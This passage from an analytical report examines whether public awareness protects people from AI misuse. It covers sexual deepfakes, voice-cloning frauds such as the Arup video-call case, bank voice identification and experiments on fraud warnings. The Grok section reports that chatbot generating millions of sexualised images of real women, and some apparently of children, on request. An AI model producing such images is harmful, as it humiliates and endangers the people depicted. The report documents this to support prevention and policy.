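In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people, most of them private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends. The estimates are rough because Website A was already growing faster than predicted in March and 4chan had just returned from an 11-day outage. The study also can't separate users who had lost their old site from people who learned of the practice through news about the law. But none of the sections showed a significant fall.

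The code cannot be recalled, but companies can still make abuse less convenient, and restrictions have had some effect. From January 2020 to August 2021, the successor's discussion forum averaged about 725 posts a month, only 9.5% of the Reddit forum's level in January 2018. Fading novelty surely explains part of that fall, and the figure leaves out the site's videos. In October 2025, one commercial app changed its terms so that it could cancel users' credits, and mentions of it on Reddit dropped sharply. One programmer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed thought even removable safeguards would stop many people, because those who want pornography have little interest in how the software works.

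### Why knowing that an image is fake helps so little

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake needs only photographs of the victim, and with some tools one is enough. Unlike a phone scam, the attack doesn't depend on any decision by the victim, so knowing that deepfakes exist gives her no chance to stop it.

Public awareness of deepfakes can help a victim a little, because an employer who has heard of them may not dismiss her over one. But even if nobody thinks the image is real, it still humiliates her, and someone can use it to threaten or extort her or to encourage strangers to harass her. Katherine Cross, a sociologist whom Farokhmanesh quotes, argued that if the videos are real enough to arouse the men who make them, they are real enough for the women in them to object. She also noticed that forum members disagreed about whether it was acceptable to fake someone they knew. They would have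 had no reason to hesitate if they had thought the videos harmless.

Vice's reporter spoke to a lesser-known YouTube celebrity who learned about a deepfake of herself when middle-school-age viewers came across it and asked if it was really her. She could tell them it wasn't, but they had already seen it, and she could barely hold back tears when she described it. The actress Scarlett Johansson knew about deepfakes but felt powerless to fight them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019).

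In the earlier model of harm, suppose that 20% of the harm from an average image comes from viewers who believe it, and that anyone who has heard of deepfakes stops believing it. If publicity reaches 60% of viewers, the harm per image falls by 12%. Publicity then does more harm than good if it increases the number of images by more than about 14%. In the invented phone scam example, attacks had to increase by 92% before publicity did net harm. The 20% is a guess, but any low figure gives a similar answer.

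A woman who knows about the threat can take her photographs offline, but that is a large sacrifice for incomplete protection. Fear of deepfakes can also keep women out of public life even if nobody targets them. Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults for *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). About 15% reported seeing harmful deepfakes, a category that included scams as well as pornography, while 90% were concerned about deepfakes spreading. Women were more likely than men to be afraid of them.

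In *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. Respondents generally thought making and sharing them was harmful, although public awareness of them was still limited. In the survey, 2.2% said they had been victims, but the true share could be higher because many people never find out that someone has made such an image of them. Even in countries with laws specifically about sexual deepfakes, some respondents reported being victims or making the images.

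### Schools and the problem of being believed

Victims benefit much more from institutions knowing about deepfake tools than from knowing about the tools themselves. A head teacher who has never heard of them may think a fake picture is genuine and discipline the girl in it for taking it. Knowing about them lets the head teacher believe her, keep the evidence, contact the police and ask websites to remove the image, most of which she cannot do alone.

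Schools have needed such procedures for several years. Medeiros and colleagues cite a count of at least 600 victims in cases reported by nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023. One North American case involved more than 60 alleged victims. In 2024, a middle school in Beverly Hills, California, expelled five students after an incident involving deepfake nudes.

General publicity had not prepared teachers for this. In 2025 Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 American teachers, one of whom said they were "utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this", which became the paper's title. None knew of a case at their own school, though most expected the problem to grow. They wanted better ways for students to report images and more teaching about consent, but disagreed about how to punish students who made them. Seventeen teachers are too few to represent the whole country.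 But the interviews took place years after deepfakes became familiar from the news, so these teachers had basic awareness of the problem but no plan for dealing with it.

Removal also depends on institutions. Puglielli and Craanen describe programmes that turn an intimate image into a digital fingerprint, which participating platforms use to block copies without a new complaint each time. The victim has to know about the programme, and the platforms have to join it. A new fake of the same person will generally have a different fingerprint, so the existing one won't block it.

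### Seven years from recognition to a federal law

If Anderson's date for the forum is right, the public took 39 days to recognise the problem, and large platforms took 97 days or slightly less to recognise it and act. If fans created the forum only after Motherboard's report, both figures are too high, although the first videos were already online by then.

The law took far longer to respond. At the end of January 2018, no single American law covered making such videos, as The Next Web noted. By 2023, 48 states had some law against sharing intimate images without consent, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025, seven and a half years after the forum opened. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person, genuine or synthetic, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026,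 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Lawmakers had heard about deepfakes by 2018, so the delay was not all recognition lag. It may have been partly because the alarm was about a different use of the technology. Vice complained that coverage soon moved from the women in the videos to fears of a faked video of a president announcing a nuclear strike. People can know that a technology exists and still prepare for the wrong use of it, as OpenAI found with its language models.

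The Act also leaves out many people who keep the abuse going. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it covers those who post the images and the platforms that host them, but not people who request images, teach others to make them or sell the tools. Users on 4chan knew about these gaps. In October 2025 one asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another replied that it had not. Some long-standing members moved their more extreme material to private groups because they thought the law didn't apply there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three websites were taking images down, though their data end in September 2025, before the removal duty applied.

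In 2026, governments were still working out how the trade operates. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a six-month project supported by Britain's AI Security Institute, traced how people create and circulate the images and which companies' services they rely on.

### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

Around the end of December 2025, the same abuse became available on X, one of the world's largest social networks. Users replied to women's photographs with public requests that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results under the original pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. By comparison, the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues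 studied had about 119,000 posts with pictures or videos in 165 days.

The response was also unusually fast. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Two days later, a little over two weeks after the surge began, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

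People who wanted such images had noticed Grok much earlier. It was mentioned 1,295 times on the 4chan thread between June and November 2025, nearly 13% of all mentions of AI models there. Regulators did little about Grok in those months. In January the requests and the results were visible to everyone on X, so victims could find the images, journalists could count them, and X could not plausibly deny what was happening.

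This supports one part of the claim that openness protects people. Visible misuse brought a response within weeks, whereas misuse discussed on an obscure forum had not. But the quick response did not make up for the scale of the misuse. A hidden service making 1,000 images a day would need more than eight years to produce as many as Grok did in those 11 days. Nearly everybody had heard of deepfakes by then, but this did not protect the women whose photographs people used.

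The quick response also depended on one company's control of the tool. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, an article about slightly altered images that spread on X without people's consent, found Grok's watermark on some of them and reported that X had repeatedly acted only after public outrage. Outrage can make X change a setting, but no company has a similar setting for tools that people have already downloaded.

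## Voice cloning since 2016: early public warnings and the frauds that followed

Publicity should help more against voice fraud than against sexual deepfakes, because a victim who doubts the voice can refuse to pay. Companies publicly demonstrated voice cloning more than two years before the first known fraud, but the victims were still surprised. This suggests that publicizing a capability is not enough by itself for people to recognize it when it is used on them.

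### Four releases of the same capability

| System | First shown | Speech needed | Who could use it | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe's VoCo | November 2016 | 20 minutes | Adobe | It was a research project for editing voiceovers |
| Lyrebird | April 2017 | 1 minute | Anyone, by 2019 | Everyone should know that voices can be copied |
| Microsoft's VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Microsoft | It was research, and carried a risk of impersonation |
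| OpenAI's Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | A few partners | Banks and the public should prepare |

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, used its annual conference to show VoCo, a program that learned a voice and then spoke whatever a user typed. HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words* describes how a recording of "I kissed my dog and my wife" became "I kissed Jordan three times". Adobe never sold the program. The company had not presented VoCo as a warning, but press coverage treated it as one. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) suggested that recorded speech might no longer count as evidence, and quoted a media lecturer who told the BBC he was "horrified". Adobe said that watermarks would help people check recordings. The Register asked whether a court might then reject a genuine recording because it had no watermark, an early version of the liar's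 dividend.

Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, took the opposite approach less than six months later. It advertised its software with an artificial conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. In its ethics statement, which Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice* quotes at length, the company admitted that people could use the software for fraud or to mislead diplomats. By making it available to anyone, the company wrote, "we want to ensure that there will be no such risks". It hoped everyone would soon know that software could copy a voice. Zhang made the same argument about GPT-2 almost two years later. Lyrebird also argued that if it held back, others would build the same thing, perhaps with worse intentions.

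Microsoft's researchers published a paper on their voice-cloning model VALL-E, along with recordings that anyone could play, but did not release the model. They acknowledged that people could use it to fool voice identification systems or impersonate others. When they announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024, they said they had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access.

OpenAI had a more explicit plan for publicity. It built Voice Engine in late 2022 and began showing it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Late that year it gave access to a few partners, including a hospital group whose doctors used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. Partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

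On 29 March 2024, OpenAI publicly previewed the model without releasing it widely. Its announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers and called for more public education about deceptive AI content. Edwards (2024), in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet*, reported that OpenAI had planned to let developers sign up that month but scaled back after considering the ethics.

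Withholding these systems made little difference to who could clone a voice. Within months of Adobe's demonstration, Lyrebird could clone a voice from a twentieth as much speech as Adobe's system needed. By the time OpenAI held back Voice Engine, other companies had been selling voice cloning to the public for more than a year. Lyrebird was right that others would build the technology. But that is a better argument for telling people about voice cloning than for giving everyone the software, and Lyrebird did not distinguish between the two in its statement.

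### The call to a British energy company

In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from a man who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of its German parent. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports that the British executive recognised his boss's slight accent and the melody of his speech. He later wrote that he found the request "rather strange", but the voice was so lifelike that he felt he had to obey.

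The thieves called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to request another payment. This raised suspicion because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number. Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a reprinted Washington Post report, says that the director then called his real boss, and while they were talking, the impostor called and demanded to speak to the director. By then the first payment had moved through Hungary to Mexico and beyond.

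It is not publicly known whether the director had heard of voice cloning. His email shows that he doubted the request but trusted the voice, as one would expect of someone who had not. In 2017 Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Lyrebird's voices had a buzz and a faint robotic sheen. Less than two years before the call, he estimated in Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* that convincing real-time imitation was still a few years away.

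The caller's voice may not have been cloned, and nobody recorded the call. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, tried commercial voice-cloning software on his own voice, found the result realistic, and concluded that the thieves had used such a product. But a talented human mimic would have left the same evidence. The insurer did not know which program the thieves might have used, so nobody can say whether Lyrebird's decision to give everyone access made any difference.

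The case became public about five months later. Symantec then said it had found at least three frauds that used imitations of executives' voices, one of which cost millions of dollars. An official at Europol, the European police agency, told the Journal that earlier attacks might have gone unreported or that police might have missed the technology. This call came 28 months after VoCo, but the first such fraud may have come sooner. Nobody keeps an archive of telephone calls comparable to the old download records that Symantec's researchers could search to find out how long secret software attacks had lasted.

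### Arup's video meeting

Irakli Beridze, who led a United Nations centre on AI and crime, said in 2019 that an unfamiliar number had finally raised suspicion in the energy case. But on a video call with the boss's voice and facial expressions, he said, "you wouldn't have any doubts at all".

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but he then joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reported a loss of $25.6 million, or 200 million Hong Kong dollars.

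He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that police learned of it on 29 January, after the money had gone. They announced the case in February without naming the firm, and Arup identified itself as the victim in May. The South China Morning Post reports that police had not seen a fake video conference used in this kind of fraud before.

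The employee recognised the signs of an old fraud, a message from someone posing as his boss, but the call seemed to be good evidence against it. Dezeen, citing CNN, writes that he felt reassured because the others on the call "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". For most of his working life, seeing and hearing several colleagues would have been an excellent check, and he needed to know that it was no longer reliable.

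Arup knew about this kind of fraud, but that did not stop a payment by a finance employee who seems to have known less about it. The firm's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that it regularly faced invoice fraud, imitated voices on WhatsApp and deepfakes, and that such attacks had increased sharply in recent months (WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*).

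The fake meeting was also cruder than the news coverage might suggest. Senior superintendent Baron Chan believed the thieves had downloaded videos in advance and added artificial voices, according to Tech Monitor. If so, the fake colleagues could not have answered freely. An unexpected question might have exposed them, but junior staff seldom interrupt a chief financial officer to check his identity.

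### Calls from relatives

Jennifer DeStefano, whose case opened this report, was one of many people to receive a call in the voice of a frightened relative. LAist describes an apparent voice-cloning scam in which at least eight older Canadians lost a combined $200,000. Victims usually discover these frauds as she did, by reaching the real relative.

These frauds are also the hardest to attribute to voice cloning. A spokesperson for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, told reporters that the agency could not estimate how many people had lost money to cloned voices. Victims usually have no recording, only a memory that the voice sounded right. That memory is weak evidence of cloning, because "grandparent scams" worked long before the technology existed. A stranger would sob into the phone, and the grandmother would supply a grandchild's name and believe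 she recognised the voice.

For the same reason, it is hard to say how much difference knowing about voice cloning would have made. Someone who has never heard of cloning may well know about the older scam, and a warning about either should lead to the same action. A warning that comes during the call may still fail, as it did for DeStefano.

### An accurate warning in January 2020

Publicity about GPT-2 and sexual deepfakes partly prepared people for the wrong misuse. Voice cloning is a cleaner test of whether publicity prepares people, because the early warnings were correct. In *Forging Voice*, Schneier (2017) thought real-time forgery was the larger risk. He asked readers to imagine an attacker on the phone who sounded like someone the victim knew, and wrote, "I don't think we're ready for this."

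The FTC held a public workshop on voice cloning on 28 January 2020. The event page, *You Don't Say* (2020), described fake calls from a grandchild in distress or a boss who wants money wired at once as likely crimes. It also reported that researchers could already clone a voice from less than five seconds of speech. The Arup fraud in Hong Kong took place almost exactly four years later.

Rupal Patel, who ran a company that made synthetic voices for people unable to speak, told the workshop that the public had not heard of voice cloning and did not realise how convincing it could be. Mona Sedky, a Justice Department lawyer, said criminals would adopt the technology because talking to victims had been costly and difficult, especially for a foreigner with an accent, and software would remove those obstacles. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who worked on detection, was more hopeful. VentureBeat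 quotes his forecast that within five years consumers who had heard enough fakes would "develop some kind of immune system".

Those five years ended in January 2025. Four months earlier, the British bank Starling had published a survey in which 46% of adults did not know that voice-cloning scams existed, nearly eight years after VoCo. The same survey found that 28% thought they had been the target of one in the past year, which would be about 15 million people. That figure is hard to believe, since few of them could have known whether a voice was artificial, and the bank was promoting a campaign against such scams. The 46% is more credible because people can report what they have heard of, though it comes from one survey in one country.

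The FTC responded slowly. In March 2023 it advised people to hang up and call the relative back, especially if the caller wanted a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or a gift card. In November, as Inside Global Tech (2023) reported, it announced a contest with a $25,000 prize for ways to protect consumers. Two months later, Arup lost about $25 million. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) named four winners and said such ideas might work before someone makes a clone, during a call, or afterwards, when someone examines a recording.

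New rules dealt with parts of the problem. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent to use them. An FTC rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect that April, and the agency proposed extending it to cover impersonating private individuals. These rules make it easier to punish companies and mass callers, but a thief who pretends to be somebody's grandson was already committing fraud, as Sedky had pointed out in 2020. She thought it was an open question whether copying a voice without permission was itself a crime.

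Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition that asked the Federal Trade Commission to hold voice-cloning companies responsible when their products enable scams. It cited the impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State.

### Banks that accept a voice as identification

Some banks let customers identify themselves by speaking. The bank's software compares each caller's voice with a stored numerical summary of the customer's voice. A fraudster with a cloned voice has to fool only the software, so public awareness of cloning gives the customer little protection. The bank has to know about the threat and act on it. It can remove the weakness completely by switching the system off, an option that a person targeted by a scam call doesn't have.

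Banks were also warned early. In 2017 Scientific American warned that cloned voices might defeat voice verification, and Schneier observed that people use voices for identification "all the time". In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a Vice reporter, used a cloned voice and his date of birth to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. Lloyds replied that its voice system was optional and safer than traditional security questions. OpenAI made its appeal to banks 13 months after Cox's test. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that some institutions still accepted a voice to authorise large transfers, and that AI had defeated such checks.

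A bank that keeps using voice identification after a warning like Cox's knows about the risk. Lloyds's comparison was reasonable, because criminals can also buy birth dates and mothers' maiden names, and customers forget passwords. A bank that drops voice identification has to replace it, and might lose more to fraud if the replacement is worse. But a bank's figures on past fraud are a poor guide to the risk from an attack that is quickly becoming cheaper. Customers also bear some of that risk, though they had no part in the decision.

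### What official figures can count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the American public. In 2025 it began marking complaints that involve AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of that.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints marked as AI-related | Share |
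|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, including false bosses | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance, including relatives in distress | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

About 71% of the $893 million is investment fraud, in which criminals use chat programs and fake videos of celebrities rather than a familiar voice on the telephone. The FBI attributes just over $5 million to fake calls from relatives in distress, about a fifth of what Arup alone lost.

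None of these numbers measures voice cloning. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the count misses victims who never suspect a clone and includes those who mistake a human impersonator for AI. It presumably also includes people who bought shares in fake AI companies. The $5 million for distress calls may include losses from calls in which no software was used.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, though losses can be wrongly marked as AI-related as well as missed. The FBI argues that total losses are so much larger than the AI-related ones that many investment victims must be failing to notice AI. This doesn't follow, because the rest of the money may have gone to criminals who used no AI, or whose AI made no difference. The category is also new, so there are no earlier figures to show whether losses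 have grown.

The figures are weak because the police cannot easily count a method of fraud that victims don't notice. A crime that looks small in official statistics then attracts little money for prevention. Better statistics would need recordings of suspicious calls, which raises the objection Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated about monitoring everyone's conversations.

### Too quiet, or too weak

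One explanation for the failure of the early warnings is that they reached too few people. A developer or a regular reader of Schneier's blog would almost certainly have heard of voice cloning in 2017, but most victims were neither. The BBC and HuffPost did reach a general audience, but only briefly, and they presented voice cloning as a curiosity, a product nobody could buy. Official warnings also compete with one another for attention. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre published 37 public announcements, on subjects from mail theft to weight-loss drugs, and only one had "deepfake" in its title.

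The other explanation is that awareness has little effect when a familiar voice urgently asks for help. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at Symantec, thought some fakes would not deceive a listener in a "calm, collected environment". Thieves prevent that calm by inventing a deadline and relying on the victim's wish to please the boss, and they blame strange sounds on a lift or a car. In Starling's survey, 8% of people said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange.

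In the earlier model of harm, the first explanation means that w, the share of targets who know about cloning, is low. The second means that e, the protection that knowledge gives, is low. Loss figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, because w and e affect losses only through their product. For example, suppose an unaware target pays 30% of the time. If 20% of people know about cloning and knowing cuts a scammer's chances by 80%, the average success rate is 25.2%. The rate is the same if 80% know and knowing cuts the scammer's chances by 20%.

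The two cases call for different remedies. If a perfect campaign then told everyone, the success rate would fall to 6% in the first case but only to 24% in the second, where 5% more attacks would be enough to cancel the campaign's benefit.

Both explanations fit the known frauds, but not equally well. Ignorance probably mattered most for families before 2023, when few people outside technology and policing had any reason to think about cloned voices. It explains the Arup case less well, because the firm knew about deepfakes and the employee was already suspicious, yet he still paid. Better general publicity might have helped him, but a rule against transferring HK$200 million on the basis of a meeting alone would have helped more.

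These cases also make publicity look less effective than it was. A fraud becomes known when somebody loses money, and the people who lose money are those who were surprised. If a thousand others had read about Lyrebird, distrusted a call and hung up, few of them would have told the police or a newspaper. Publicity clearly did not help everyone recognize the fraud, but a list of victims cannot show how many people it protected. Finding that out requires comparing people who received a warning with people who did not.

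### Call-backs and family passwords

The energy company's director uncovered the fraud by phoning his boss, Arup's employee by contacting head office, and DeStefano by speaking to her daughter. None of them had to detect anything artificial in the voice. The director and the Arup employee made these checks only after the money had gone.

A call-back works because a thief can fake the number that appears on an incoming call, but cannot normally answer when the victim dials the real person. It only works if the victim already had the number, since one given in a suspicious email may belong to the thief. SecureWorld writes that calling back "a 'known' number" is no longer a reliable check. That seems too pessimistic if the number comes from the company's own records, although thieves sometimes persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to them. The FBI received 971 complaints about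 such transfers in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise.

It is best to require a call-back for every request for money, whether or not it seems odd. A finance department can make the call compulsory above a certain sum and require a second employee to approve the payment. Staff then do not have to decide whether to risk offending the chief executive by questioning a request. The rule also counters secrecy, which the thieves used against Arup. An employee who believes a transaction is confidential will hesitate to ask a colleague about it unless company policy requires it.

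Families cannot always check a call by calling back. The grandson may really be in hospital with his phone switched off, and the scammer will try to keep his grandmother on the line. Families can prepare for this by agreeing on a password, never putting it online, and requiring it from anyone who calls in trouble. A scammer who cloned the grandson's voice from public videos would not know the password. The FBI recommended such passwords in December 2024, eight years after Adobe's demonstration.

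Passwords have weaknesses. A frightened child may forget the word, and so may the parent. A scammer can avoid giving it by sobbing that there is no time or by posing as a police officer calling on the child's behalf. A family told of a kidnapping may ask for proof that the victim is alive, but in December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering pictures and videos to provide it. The family can at least ask for the password too, which those pictures cannot contain.

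Advice such as "hang up and ring your grandson" carries almost no attention hazard. It gives criminals no new idea, names no product, and works as well against a human impersonator as against a cloned voice. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, expected people to adopt such habits without much help. He wrote in 2017 that people trusted fax machines at first, as they trusted posted documents, and became careful after one or two frauds against banks. But banks had staff whose job was to learn from those frauds, while a family may get only one such call and has to agree on a code word beforehand.

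## Experiments on warnings: whether knowing a trick exists protects people

Several research teams have studied tricks such as scams, malicious email and fake videos, comparing people who know about the trick with people who don't. Their estimates range from no benefit to about three-quarters fewer victims. The largest estimates come from a survey and from a test given minutes after the warning.

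### People who had already heard of the scam

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The Bureau's research institute ran the study with Stanford University and the education foundation of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Of the people who had heard of the scam before it reached them, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the rest. If knowledge caused the whole gap, it would prevent about 74% of losses, or e = 0.74 in the earlier model of harm.

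The kind of scam could explain some of the gap. Only 3% of the people who reported a fake tax collector had lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported an online shopping scam. If 80% of the 200 people in the tax group had heard of their scam, but only 10% of the 157 in the shopping group, then 7% of the people with prior knowledge would have lost money, compared with 37% of the others, even if knowing had helped nobody. The 80% and 10% are invented, but more people have probably heard of fake tax collectors than of any particular fake shop.

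Scam type probably doesn't explain everything. The FINRA Foundation later compared four types of fraud, including phishing and shopping scams. Most risk factors varied by type, but people who didn't already know about the scam were generally at higher risk.

The survey also relied on volunteers. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. People who lost money (the median loss was $600) may prefer to say the trick was new to them.

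### Randomised tests of fraud education

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 1,976 American adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, another read the same information, and the third got no lesson. The lesson covered five persuasion techniques, such as promising huge returns or inventing a deadline, and did not describe any particular scheme. Participants then rated how likely they were to invest in each of three offers, two of which the researchers had adapted from real frauds.

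On a scale from 1 to 10, people without a lesson rated their interest in the frauds at 5.4 on average, slightly higher than their interest in the genuine offer. People who had just had a lesson rated the frauds a little over 3, about 40% lower. Their interest in the genuine offer was only 7% lower after the video and 12% lower after the text, so they had mostly become better at telling the offers apart.

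Six months later, people who had received a single lesson were about as interested in the frauds as people who had received none. Half of the taught participants had repeated the lesson after three months, in the other format. Their interest in the frauds was 9.5% below that of the untaught group, and they were no less interested in the genuine offers. Nearly all of this benefit was among the two-thirds of participants who scored higher on cognitive tests. In the lowest third, people who had only read the text saw less risk of losing money on the frauds than untaught people did.

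Nobody in that study could lose any money. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment that came closer to a real scam. Elderly volunteers phoned people who had fallen for telemarketing frauds and warned some of them about fraud. Two or four weeks later, a researcher called with a fake offer to help them get a government grant for a $279 fee.

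Some people had been warned about this exact scam, and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer without hesitation. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but it worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, though it tended to make people accept sceptically rather than refuse. This result suggests that specific warnings, which advisers often recommend, are stronger at first but may not last as long.

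The best evidence on real fraud comes from a Danish bank. In September 2020, Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking site, warning that criminals were phoning people and posing as the bank, the tax authorities or the police. It told them to hang up and call the bank. In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) compared the bank's 247 known fraud victims from the six months before and after the message with 1,200 other customers. They tested whether fraud fell among customers over 40 relative to younger ones, and whether customers just above the age limit were defrauded less often than those just below it. They found no significant effect in either comparison.

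Telephone fraud was a good subject for the message, since it accounted for 149 of the 247 cases. Some customers may never have opened the message. The anti-fraud staff also found it awkward to ask customers to trust the bank's advice to distrust callers from the bank. With so few victims, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Phishing training at a hospital group

The largest of these experiments was about phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into clicking a link or giving up a password. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group, sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Employees who clicked a link saw one of four training pages, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

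Trained employees had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a relative reduction of about a tenth. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked a link about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked one about the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Employees left the training page within ten seconds in more than half of the sessions and finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than those who did not, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital group also required a yearly security course, but employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

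Because of that course, even the control group knew about phishing. The experiment therefore measured the value of extra training, not of hearing about phishing for the first time. Ho and colleagues also describe two studies by another team. One followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training did no good. The other, smaller study found that training worked no better than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed another test. If so, the lesson itself may add very little beyond the reminder.

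### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What people knew or received | When researchers measured the effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLiema and colleagues | Had heard of the scam | During a real scam | 74% fewer lost money (not randomised) |
| Burke and colleagues | One short lesson | Minutes later | About 40% less interest in frauds |
| Burke and colleagues | One short lesson | Six months later | None detected |
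| Burke and colleagues | A lesson and a reminder | Three months after the reminder | 9.5% less interest in frauds |
| Jensen and colleagues | One message from a bank | Up to six months later | None detected |
| Ho and colleagues | A training page after each mistake | In later months | About 10% less likely to click |

Time is probably the biggest factor, because the investment lesson was the same in each case and its 40% benefit disappeared within six months. Attention also matters, because people taking a survey had the lesson in front of them, while bank customers and hospital staff could close the page.

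The survey's figure of 74% is probably too high for the reasons given above, but it may also reflect the effect of repeated exposure, which the experiments miss. People who have "heard of" a scam have often heard of it several times. News stories were by far the most common source of information about scams in the survey, and more than 40% of respondents had learned about them from other people. Repeated coverage of a new AI capability may work like a series of reminders. A single announcement in March will probably do little to protect a mother who gets the scam call in September, unless she has agreed on a family password in the meantime.

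### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Warnings about artificial voices and videos often tell people to look or listen for flaws. This advice made some sense a few years ago. Studies of older voice generators found that listeners could tell real from artificial speech 70% to 80% of the time, but listeners do worse with current generators.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used software from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener made that judgment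 11% of the time.

Another 300 listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial. They heard one clip at a time and correctly identified 61% of the clones, when guessing would have given 50%. They also labelled 33% of the real voices as artificial. If 1,000 families got an urgent call in a relative's voice, 10 of the calls were clones, and every family acted on judgments as accurate as these, they would reject six fraudsters and 323 real relatives.

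The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. The speakers were also strangers, and a mother knows her son's voice better than a stranger's. But the listeners were calm and had nothing else to think about, which may have made the task easier.

Newer work is no more encouraging. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, from September 2025, found that listeners were consistently biased towards calling voice clones human. In March 2026, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reported that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but didn't help them tell it from real speech. The researchers hope better training could teach people to use the differences their brains pick up. But voice generators are improving, so such training may not stay useful for long.

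### Warnings that also discredit real videos

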